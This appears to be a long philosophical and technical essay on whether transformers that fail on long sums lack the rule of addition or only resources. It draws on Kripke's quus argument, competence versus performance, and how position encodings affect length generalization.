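The requirement that nothing in the structure may change looks too strict even for the adding machine, because a ninth wheel is a new part with a new linkage. But the ninth wheel is a copy of the eighth and connects to its neighbour in the same way, so a mechanic can fit it without supplying any more information about addition. Miller and Chomsky's condition, that the device needs no additional instruction, fits this case better.

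A transformer comes closer to meeting even the strict requirement. It applies the same parameters at every position and keeps the vectors computed there available to later positions. With one token per digit, a sum of two 4-digit numbers takes 10 tokens, including the plus and equals signs, and a sum of two 400-digit numbers takes 802. Each layer can draw on vectors from 802 positions instead of 10, while the parameters stay the same. The longer input creates new connections, since the last position can use information from 801 earlier ones, but the network calculates the strength of every connection with the same formula.

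*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* also points out that information at one position in a transformer can direct attention to another, much as a conventional computer looks up an address in its memory. So Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network can't gain memory without changing its program doesn't hold for transformers.

A transformer's memory differs from a tape. A Turing machine follows the same instructions everywhere on its tape, whereas a position encoding makes location part of the transformer's calculation. Extra memory may therefore include locations that didn't occur in training. Attention weights sum to one however long the input is, so each stored item may get a smaller share. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input doesn't add sequential steps unless the model writes out intermediate results and reads them back. Most large language models also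 have a maximum input length.

I would not call these differences fatal to the defence, but they complicate it.

A model's memory can grow while its method of using that memory stops working. It is then unclear whether the model lacks a resource or part of the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would have settled this question for every network. Without it, researchers have to examine each model individually.

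### Comparing people and machines fairly

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machine learning, mostly to image recognition, and begins with two cases from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. In the other case, trainers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed to learn grammar even when he didn't need to speak, his failure is better evidence that he lacked the ability than not speaking would have been.

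Firestone recommends giving machines people's limits, giving people machines' limits, or adapting the task to suit each. A fair human comparison for a transformer that has to output a 20-digit total immediately, starting from the left, would be a person calling out the digits in that order without paper. Few people could do it, because a carry from the far right can change the first digit.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an unfair comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even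 on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human experiment. This doesn't prove that the models had the ability all along, because the examples may have taught them something besides what the task was. But the people had help too, so the original result is poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the question of whether a language model knows anything. They list three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence. The task may make demands unrelated to the ability in question. The system may be allowed too little computation, like a student who can solve a problem with pen and paper but not mentally. Or another process may interfere. Nanda and colleagues found such interference in a network that learned clock arithmetic,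 in which 9 + 5 gives 2. Memorized answers kept disrupting the network's output after it had formed a general procedure.

Millière and Rathkopf consider a demand irrelevant to the ability if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. This test is hard to apply to long sums. A transformer has to find the right digits to add short numbers too, so its failure to find them in longer numbers would count as a lack of competence. But a person's memory also contributes to every sum they do in their head, and nobody treats its limits as ignorance of addition. Millière and Rathkopf treat limits on computation as a separate kind of obstacle, which seems right, but this leaves open how to classify a failure to find digits.

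### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to. In their sense, a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They don't assume that models have intentions. The model's attempts need to succeed reliably under only one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and method of choosing output tokens.

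They suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when, and only when, the experimenter changes something that matters to the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add.

If a model fails on 21-digit sums, but its wrong answers change with the digits and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign, it is trying to add. Its failures then count against the capability under those conditions, though it may still succeed with a different prompt. If its answers don't depend on the digits in this way, its failures don't count against the capability. This rule could make failures too easy to excuse, and Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about a capability that a model tries to exercise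 on only a narrow range of inputs.

Their definition best fits restricted functions, such as their own example of adding positive two-digit integers. A model with a maximum input length can't succeed on sums of every length under any conditions, so on a strict reading it can have at most the capability to add numbers of up to $n$ digits. Attributing unlimited addition to the model requires a further claim about what it would do with more room, like the one Miller and Chomsky made about device F.

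Memorized answers are a harder case. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones. Harding and Sharadin think a man who has memorized every vase can fairly be credited with the ability to judge whether vases are forgeries. These views are compatible, because there are finitely many vases but infinitely many sums. A complete table for numbers of up to $n$ digits computes $\text{add}_n$, but no finite table computes addition for numbers of every length.

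### Approximating a rule

Researchers have attributed people's difficulty with nested sentences to limited memory, and *Whither symbols* suggests that similar arguments may apply to at least some failures of networks on long sequences. The paper also claims more generally that a symbolic system can be the right description of what a network computes even if the network only approximates it. Its reason is that symbolic systems such as arithmetic generated the network's training data, which helps to explain the network's answers.

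Training on correct sums isn't enough to justify the description, though, because the plain GPT-2 in Barman and colleagues' experiment was trained that way and still got most sums wrong within its training range. Approximation is also different from a shortage of resources. An adding machine with too few wheels applies the right rule as far as it can, whereas a network that approximates addition on short numbers may have nothing that applies to longer ones. Anyone who says a model approximates addition has to specify the inputs over which the approximation holds, and for many of these models that would bring back the qualification "up to $n$ digits".

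### Millière's doubts

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, questions whether, and in what form, the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. Many human failures have temporary causes that experimenters can control to reveal what a person knows. A poor method of eliciting answers from a model, or a mismatched comparison with people, can also make the model look worse than it is. But Millière doesn't regard this as equivalent to the linguists' distinction.

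He finds closer parallels inside the network. Sometimes a network misrepresents a grammatical feature that it can represent correctly, and researchers can show this by altering its internal state. Several mechanisms may also compete to determine the output. Both cases provide evidence of a capacity that the network's behaviour doesn't always reflect.

His point about temporary causes is awkward for anyone who blames a transformer's failures on its design, because a model's number of layers is fixed, while a distracted person can try again in a quiet room. But a person's working memory also stays about the same size from day to day, and Miller and Chomsky still counted it as a limit on performance because people can make up for it by writing things down.

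Millière also warns that critics may apply a double standard, expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model before they credit it with competence while ignoring people's mistakes. If some of a model's errors come from interference between mechanisms, it may be fair to discount them too. If people's performance is closer to their competence than linguists usually assume, people's errors under matched conditions should also count.

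### Three tests for a resource limit

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that one failure proves a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rejects that inference, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that other evidence supports. But failures beyond the training length are not isolated. If a defender could attribute every such failure to some resource limit, no result could count against the claim that a model computes addition.

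Three tests can prevent this. They combine points from Fodor and Pylyshyn, Miller and Chomsky, and several later authors, none of whom sets out all three.

1. Errors should increase with the load, meaning how much the procedure has to store or do, and not merely with the novelty of the input.
2. More of the resource, with the rule unchanged, should restore correct answers.
3. The errors should be ones that the procedure would make when short of that resource.

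Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences show how to test whether load, rather than novelty, causes a failure. People can't follow nested clauses but can follow a chain of clauses of similar length. For some transformers, load clearly isn't the cause. When Anil and colleagues varied only the number of ones, their models failed even on strings with fewer ones than in training, which should be no harder for a model that goes through the bits in order. Shintani's transformer failed when given extra zeros, which add very little work. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, became gradually less accurate as sums got longer, as one would expect if load were the cause.

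Novelty and load can be hard to separate, because unfamiliar material may itself require more work. Millière and Rathkopf describe an example from a dispute about letter puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered alphabet requires a model to count positions, which models did badly without a tool. If they are right, the unfamiliar alphabet caused errors by adding to the load.

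This test, based on Miller and Chomsky's devices, gives the model more of the resource. The difficulty is keeping the rule unchanged. Further training alters the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, though they accept that a little retraining can give indirect evidence about the old one. A calculator program attached to the model would use its own rule for adding.

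Comparisons between different models are weak evidence for the same reason. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without extended reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Models that reasoned at length did better, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. But these models were also trained differently, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole improvement.

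Geiping and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, which Millière and Rathkopf describe. Their language model runs the same layers repeatedly, and the experimenter chooses how many times. For one question, the model was given a sentence about someone who had to get larger jars to make lamps, and was asked whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big. After a few runs the model favoured "jars", and after more runs it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The parameters and the question were the same throughout. The task wasn't arithmetic, but an experiment on addition could take the same form.

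A model that succeeds when it can write out steps may be using a procedure that it doesn't use in a single pass. Similarly, someone who estimates totals in their head might add column by column on paper. Their answers would improve, but that wouldn't show that they had been adding by columns in their head. A failure to improve isn't decisive either, because the model may not have learned to use written steps.

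Miller and Chomsky thought that a good model of a speaker should have the same limitations as people do. Similarly, an adder short of resources should make recognizable mistakes. For example, someone who forgets the carry from the tens column when adding 4,758 and 3,967 gets 8,625, exactly 100 less than the correct total of 8,725. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws a similar contrast between language models and ordinary computers, whose rounding errors on long decimals are systematic and stay within guaranteed bounds. Shintani's transformer also made systematic errors on three-digit sums, but they fitted a different rule, not an adder short of space.

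Whether a resource limit explains an error depends on the procedure. Miller and Chomsky give the example of strings such as aacbb, which have any number of a's, then one c, then any number of b's. A device that analyses aacbb as a c inside two nested pairs of a and b needs two levels of working space, and it fails if it has only one. A much simpler machine could recognize all such strings, however long, by checking that the letters come in the right order. The same error can therefore be expected under one procedure and inexplicable under another. Anyone who blames a resource limit should name the procedure and the resource before looking at the errors, because afterwards they could find a procedure to fit almost any pattern of mistakes.

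## The view that behaviour cannot settle which function is computed

Anyone who blames a wrong total on a lack of memory must assume that the system was adding. Critics who say it never learned to add also assume that addition is the function to measure it against. On a third view, the system's answers can't justify either assumption. The best-known argument for this view comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is about what people mean by the word "plus".

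### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Quus (⊕) matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so 68 ⊕ 57 = 5. According to the sceptic, you should have answered 5 if you wanted to go on using "plus" as before. Your past answers can't refute this, because quus agrees with every sum you have ever done, including 56 + 56 = 112. The number 57 is only an example, since everyone has some largest number that they have added, and the sceptic can put the threshold just above it. The 5 is arbitrary too, so infinitely many functions fit any finite record of answers.

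The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that 125 is the right answer to "68 + 57" only if 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 and your "+" stands for addition. The sceptic accepts the first condition and questions only the second. He also grants that your memory and arithmetic are perfect, so the puzzle is what makes it true that you meant one function and not the other, rather than how you could find out which you meant. If you reply that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant "quount", which differs from counting in cases you haven't met.

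This argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that transformers are worse than people at following rules. Barman and colleagues apply it to a model's training data instead of a person's past sums, and argue that success on finitely many examples doesn't establish that the model has the rule. He and Wu proved that a quus-like twin exists for many kinds of learner.

### What a person or a model would answer

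An obvious reply is that what you mean depends on what you would say, not only on what you have said. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if struck. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 last week, you would have answered 125, so you were disposed to add and not to "quadd".

Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. Your dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that gives the sum for numbers you could handle and 5 for all others.

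Kripke also objected that people have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding incorrectly. But if Smith means whatever function fits his dispositions, then he means a kind of addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Kripke thought this pointed to a deeper problem, which is that meaning concerns what someone should say and a disposition only concerns what they will say.

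For a transformer, the objection about mistakes matters more than the one about finitude. A researcher can give 41-digit numbers to a model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and record the result. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it has a definite disposition for every input that fits within its maximum length. Take a model that is always right up to 40 digits and nearly always wrong beyond that. Read literally, its dispositions give the function

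$$F(x,y) = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y < 10^{40} \\ m(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m(x,y)$ is whatever the model outputs. $F$ is a quus-like function, and the model computes it without a single error. Kripke's sceptic had to invent a departure from addition that nobody had observed, whereas here the departure is on record.

A wrong 41-digit total is therefore a mistake if the model computes $\text{add}$ and a correct answer if it computes $F$. If the model computes $\text{add}_{40}$, the total is neither, because $\text{add}_{40}$ is undefined for numbers of that length. We could learn more about $m$ from further tests, but not which of these descriptions to use.

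### Machines that break down

Kripke applied his argument to machines in a long footnote to the book and then in lectures in 1984, where he spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) gives an account based on a transcript of one lecture. Kripke's target was functionalism, which in its computational form compares mental states to the states of a computer running a program. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) treats the argument as a corollary of Kripke's case against dispositions.

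Actual machines have limited storage, which matters less for addition than for multiplication. Kripke explained in the lecture that a machine with fixed storage can add but can't multiply. If the digits arrive column by column, an adder only has to remember the carry. But every physical machine also makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down, so none gives the right answer to every question. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below some enormous $N$, and zero otherwise. If $N$ is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever meet a case in which multiplication and nultiplication differ. The problem is to explain what makes it true that a machine computes one and not the other.

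Kripke's main point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property of an object. A machine malfunctions only in relation to the program it is supposed to run. This is a problem for the reply that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. A jammed gear is a fault in an adding machine, but Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out that relative to some eccentric program the jammed gear would be working correctly and a gear that turned freely would be faulty. We rarely notice this because we usually know what a machine's designers intended, which we wouldn't know if the machine had fallen from the sky.

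*A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) discusses a wire that is a close parallel to a model with a training length. The wire carries electrical pulses, and when $n$ pulses go in, $n$ come out, so it seems to compute the identity function, $f(n) = n$. But suppose it can carry at most 10 pulses and gives no output when more arrive. It could be a limited device for identity or a perfect device for "quidentity", which returns numbers up to 10 unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones. An engineer can explain why the pulses stop, but the explanation fits both descriptions.

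Ramos-Díaz concludes that physical facts never determine which function a device computes, and that people, who do follow definite rules, must have abilities that go beyond the physical. One can reject this conclusion about people and still accept the point about the wire, that we can call it "limited" only if we have already chosen a function it fails to compute fully.

### Where a standard could come from

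Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) say in *On malfunctioning software* that an artefact dysfunctions when it does not, or cannot, do what it is supposed to do. What a model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits is supposed to do with a 41-digit number could depend on the designer's intention, the training objective, the users' practice or the model's internal procedure.

The model malfunctions at 41 digits if its designers wanted a program that adds numbers of any length, but the same model works correctly if they wanted one to check invoices whose totals never come near 40 digits. *Computational Intention* distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of taking it to be a specification. In those terms, the equation for addition becomes a standard for a model only when someone adopts it as one.

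A machine's answer can be wrong because its designer intended a different one, but that intention doesn't make the machine compute the intended function. If someone builds a machine to add and it always outputs 0, it doesn't compute addition. Intentions are also a weaker guide to what a network computes than to what a cash register computes, because a designer chooses the register's mechanism, whereas training produces the network's.

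The training objective is the quantity that training tries to minimize. For a model that learns only sums, it is typically

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(x+y \mid x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D(x,y)$ is the share of training examples that ask for $x+y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the correct total. With a training length of 40 digits, $D$ is zero for all longer numbers. We can therefore replace $x+y$ in the formula with a function that equals $x+y$ up to 40 digits and gives 5 for every longer sum, without changing $L$ for any setting of the parameters. The objective provides grounds for calling an answer an error within the training range but not at 41 digits, so the standard it sets is $\text{add}_{40}$.

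Feser, following Buechner, similarly argues that whatever program natural selection has supposedly given the brain, some other program would have had equal survival value. A large language model's objective is less clear-cut than the formula above, because its training text contains sums of many lengths, and long sums become rare with no definite cutoff.

In a solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gave up looking for a fact about an isolated speaker and turned to the speaker's community. Its members can say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if the wrong answers look like slips in the same procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be too bizarre to count as a slip.

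By this standard, it matters how the model fails. Users may reasonably go on saying that it adds if each of its 41-digit totals is off by one dropped carry, but they probably won't if half the digits are missing. Both cases can produce an exact-match score of zero, so even someone who accepts the community's standard needs to look at the wrong answers.

Barman and colleagues doubt that this solution carries over to models. A benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements, so it doesn't provide the continual correction that a speaker gets from other people. A model in public use is closer to the speaker's situation, because its developers can collect complaints and train it further. But that training changes the model's parameters, and it isn't obvious that a later correction can settle what the earlier model was computing.

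They also point out that a practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what ability produces them. This seems right. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, and the plus sign fits that definition well. Users who type it mean addition, so a wrong 41-digit total is a wrong answer to their question, whatever function the model computes.

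The internal procedure seems the most promising standard because it belongs to the model itself. It was the reason for saying that the adding machine computes $\text{add}$ and the stored table computes only $\text{add}_8$. By this standard, there is more reason to say that a model computes $\text{add}$ if it applies one rule to every column than if it has 40 separate mechanisms, one for each column.

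A follower of Kripke will reply that the parts of a mechanism need interpretation too, since what we call the carry might represent something that differs from a carry in cases that never arise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further and claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states. Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails, and develops an account of what implementing a computation requires. If internal structure does constrain which computations a system implements, examining a network can rule out programs that are consistent with its answers. But if the mechanism itself stops working at 41 digits, someone still has to decide whether that is a fault or the limit of what the mechanism does.

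### Ideal conditions

Defenders of a model often say that it would add longer numbers under better conditions. Kripke considered the same reply for people, who might give the right sum if they had bigger brains and longer lives. He thought nobody knows what people would do if their brains "had been stuffed with sufficient extra matter". They might go insane or start quadding. We could say instead that people would give the sum if they had the means to carry out their intentions, but this is circular because it assumes they intended to add.

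The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a thing can have dispositions we cannot test. An ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though we cannot take it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas someone who could add unimaginably long numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain Jones could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not conclude from this that Jones has the potential to be world champion.

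With networks, researchers can sometimes carry out the experiment Kripke thought hopeless for people. For example, He and Wu enlarged their machine's memory after training, and could then observe what it did. The circularity returns when someone has to decide which changes count as improving the conditions. Suppose one change to a model's position encoding makes it give correct 41-digit sums, and another makes it answer 5 to all of them. If we call the first change ideal because it yields sums, we have assumed what was in question. A defender can avoid this by describing the change beforehand in terms that don't refer to sums, for example as more memory of the same kind.

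Jared Warren has tried to define normal conditions for people without circularity. He proposes that Jones means addition if Jones would give the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations where nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with clear thinking. The proportion of wrong answers must also tend towards zero as Jones answers more questions. An objection in the encyclopedia is that Jones might still mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly, and that only a condition about what Jones means could rule this out.

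Even if Warren's definition works for Jones and lets us credit people with addition despite their slips, it would count against crediting the transformer with addition. The model fails on a 41-digit sum in its normal state, with nothing like drink or exhaustion affecting it, and its proportion of wrong answers won't approach zero if the questions keep including long sums.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that for machines, a small addition to the usual definition of physical computation is enough to escape the circle. The wire that carries pulses was originally his example. As Ramos-Díaz presents it, the laws of physics guarantee that as many pulses come out as go in, if nothing intervenes and the conductor works normally. Ramos-Díaz objects that appeals to normal operation presuppose the function they are meant to establish.

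That objection seems overstated for a wire that corrodes, since a physicist can describe corrosion without having any function in mind. It is much more convincing for a wire whose construction limits it to 10 pulses, because nothing has gone wrong with that wire when an eleventh arrives. The model with a training length of 40 digits resembles the second wire, because none of its parts breaks when it receives a longer number.

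The philosopher David Lewis suggested another way to choose between addition and quaddition. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that their instances really are alike. Someone who adds keeps doing the same thing when the numbers get large, whereas someone who quadds does something different, so addition is the better candidate for what we mean. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, and Burgess says he can respond to the idea only with an incredulous stare.

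In Kripke's example, both functions fit every answer that Jones has given, so naturalness is only needed to choose between two functions that fit equally well. The transformer's long answers fit $F$ but not addition, so a follower of Lewis would have to say how many wrong answers the naturalness of addition can outweigh.

### Examinations and chip tests

People trust calculators without first answering Kripke's sceptic. Li (2025), in *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, observes that schools examine children and manufacturers test chips. These tests don't refute the sceptic, but they provide what Li calls an "operational guarantee" that the child or chip behaves as if it follows the rule, which seems to be all we want in practice.

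Li then asks what test a language model should have to pass, and doubts that a high score is enough. In an experiment by Yuntian Deng, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, multiplied 4-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who can multiply 4-digit numbers perfectly passes the exam, and teachers don't set longer problems. Teachers also ask to see the working and forgive a few slips if the method is right. Li is sceptical about doing the same with models, because written steps are more output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Analysis of a network's internal workings would be better evidence, but Li considered it limited to fairly simple networks and problems. Without it, Li thinks it is too early to say that language models can't learn certain rules.

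I think the comparison with exams gives a reason for caution about models. A short exam is good evidence about chips and children only because of what else we know. The manufacturer knows the chip's circuit, and children who have learned the school method on short numbers can usually manage longer ones, given paper and patience. But many transformers that are almost perfect up to their training length fail on inputs only a little longer. The practical reasoning that justifies a teacher in trusting a child with a longer sum therefore also justifies not trusting a transformer with one until somebody has tested it, and this reasoning doesn't depend on Kripke's puzzle.

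### Describing only what the tests cover

Anyone who finds the dispute pointless can take a deflationary view and ascribe the restricted function, along with the tested range and the measured error rate. For the plain Llama-3.2-1B in Barman and colleagues' experiment, that means addition of numbers of up to 15 digits, with 94% exact match. On this view, there is no further question whether the model really adds. Saying that a system "computes addition" is an idealization, like treating a surface as frictionless. It can be very useful for a calculator and misleading for this model.

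Egan argues in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that ascribing a mathematical function to a device is not an idealization merely because it leaves out much about the device and its surroundings, since otherwise all theorizing would be idealization. The restricted description of the Llama model omits nearly everything about the model but is still true, whereas the unrestricted description, taken literally, is false of any sum that the model gets wrong.

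The restricted description also goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 3,000 sums drawn at random from the $10^{80}$ pairs of numbers with at most 40 digits, and the model gets them all right. A model that erred on 0.1% of pairs would have only a $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, chance of passing this test, so we can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But a rate just under 0.1% would still leave nearly $10^{77}$ wrong answers. The test also provides little evidence about short sums, because 99% of these pairs contain at least one 40-digit number. A strict deflationist should therefore report an error rate for a particular way of choosing sums and hesitate to ascribe even $\text{add}_{40}$.

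Realists, who think there is a fact about which function a system computes, have a stronger objection. Wei's cellular automaton learned from 16-bit sums and then added million-bit numbers correctly. Suppose that a transformer also gets every 16-bit sum right but fails at 18 bits. Before anyone tried longer numbers, a deflationist would have described both systems the same way, as adding 16-bit numbers without error. But the systems already differed in some way that affected how they would handle longer numbers, since nobody altered either of them between the tests. A deflationist can extend the automaton's range to a million bits after the test, but this records the difference without explaining it.

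Deflationists can reply that the automaton's design explains the difference between the two systems, because it applies one rule to every cell and rounds away small errors. They need not add that the automaton computes unlimited addition. Realists will answer that computing addition just is having such a procedure, one that yields the sum for as long as there are cells and time. The two sides then agree about how the systems work and differ mainly over whether to say that the automaton "computes unlimited addition". But neither side could have explained the difference from the 16-bit answers, because both systems gave the same ones.

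## How position encodings make addition and copying fail

To add two numbers, a transformer has to match the digits that belong in the same column, and it uses the position encoding to do this. Many errors on longer sums occur because the model can't match these digits. If the encoding is part of the model's memory, the failure is a limit on capacity, like an adding machine having too few wheels for the sum. But if the encoding is part of the rule for addition, the model lacks a complete rule for adding longer numbers.

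### Finding the digits of a column

Researchers often write the numbers backwards, units first, so that the carry moves in the same direction as the model writes. The sum 358 + 264 = 622 then becomes 853 + 462 = 226.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8 | 5 | 3 | + | 4 | 6 | 2 | = | 2 | 2 | 6 |

At the equals sign in position 8, the model has to output the units digit of the total. It needs the 8 from seven positions back and the 4 from three positions back. Their sum is 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. At position 9 it needs the 5 and the 6, again seven and three positions back, and 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1 again. At position 10, 3 + 2 + 1 gives 6.

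The two distances are the same for every column, but they depend on how long the numbers are. For two $n$-digit numbers they are

$$d_1 = 2n+1, \qquad d_2 = n$$

The two matching digits are 13 and 6 positions back when adding six-digit numbers, 15 and 7 for seven-digit numbers, and 61 and 30 for thirty-digit numbers. A model trained on numbers of up to six digits has never had to attend to a matching digit 15 positions back.

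Adding two digits is much easier to learn than finding them, because a column has only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and short sums can contain them all. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that finding the digits is the main difficulty. When they trained models on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11-digit numbers, the models often summed digits adjacent to the correct ones. A model would make this mistake if it kept looking 10 positions back for the second number's digit when it needed to look 11 back. Writing the matching digits side by side in the input didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring digits of the answer.

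### How each encoding breaks

An attention score compares two vectors, a query $q_i$ computed at position $i$ and a key $k_j$ computed at position $j$. The score and the resulting weight are

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Most position encodings change either the vectors or the score.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used learned absolute position vectors. Training finds one vector for each position, and the model adds it to the vector of the token there. If the training inputs have at most 40 tokens, training never adjusts a vector for position 41. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a model has no encoding for positions that didn't occur in training, so its maximum length is fixed. Even if the program reserves a vector for position 41,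 that vector still holds its random starting values.

The original transformer of 2017 computed its absolute vectors from sines and cosines. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) compares these to the hands of several clocks. In a small example with four hands, the fastest turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by 0.001. The slowest hand turns about 2 degrees over 40 positions. By position 500 it has turned 29 degrees, to an angle that never occurred in training. The formula gives a vector at every position, but the rest of the network was not trained to use vectors with that angle.

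Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is the usual choice in today's large models. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_\phi$ is a rotation by the angle $\phi$ and $\theta$ is the angle per position, then

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q_i)\cdot(R_{j\theta}\,k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k_j)$$

so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where the pair stands. That would be ideal if the matching digit were always at the same distance. But the distance grows with the numbers, and a greater distance brings combinations of angles for which training never adjusted the scores.

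ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty $r(i-j)$ from each attention score, so nearby tokens get more weight. With $r = 0.25$, the score of a digit 7 positions back drops by 1.75, and that of a digit 61 positions back drops by 15.25, which shrinks its weight relative to an unpenalized token by a factor of about four million. The query and key have to match well enough to outweigh this penalty, and short sums never require a match that strong.

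The encoding in T5, a Google language model, adds a learned number to the attention score for each distance, and uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. Every distance therefore has a trained value, but if the threshold is 32, the encoding can't distinguish the right digit 61 positions back from its neighbour 60 positions back.

A language model can also work without a position encoding, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. If attention spreads evenly over $t$ tokens, the marker at the start of the input gets a weight of $1/t$, from which the network can work out $t$. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer can recover positions without an encoding. But this signal soon becomes faint, as the weight falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

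In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that limited precision can erase such a signal. They consider models without a position encoding, and some with distance penalties, that add up the attention terms one by one and round after each step. Once a run of identical letters is long enough, another letter doesn't change the result, just as adding 1 to 1,000 changes nothing if you keep only three significant digits. Under their assumptions, such a model can't both copy a long run and stop in the right place, however wide it is. This is a resource limit, though the proof doesn't cover rotary encoding or other ways of adding up the terms.

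### The comparisons of 2023

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared sinusoidal vectors, rotary encoding, ALiBi, T5's method and no position encoding. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity, with three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding. For most tasks, the training length was 20 and the test length went up to 40.

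Nearly all the models did well up to the training length. On longer inputs, T5's method was the best of the four encodings, ALiBi was in the middle, and sinusoidal vectors and rotary encoding did poorly. Models without a position encoding did as well as those using T5's method, or better. Their attention patterns were also most similar to those of the T5 models, so they had apparently learned to use relative distance on their own.

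In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tried to make sure that no position in the test would be new to the model. For a training input of five tokens, they drew five numbers between 1 and 2,048, such as 3, 210, 611, 1,500 and 1,987, and used them in increasing order as the positions. They trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 tokens.

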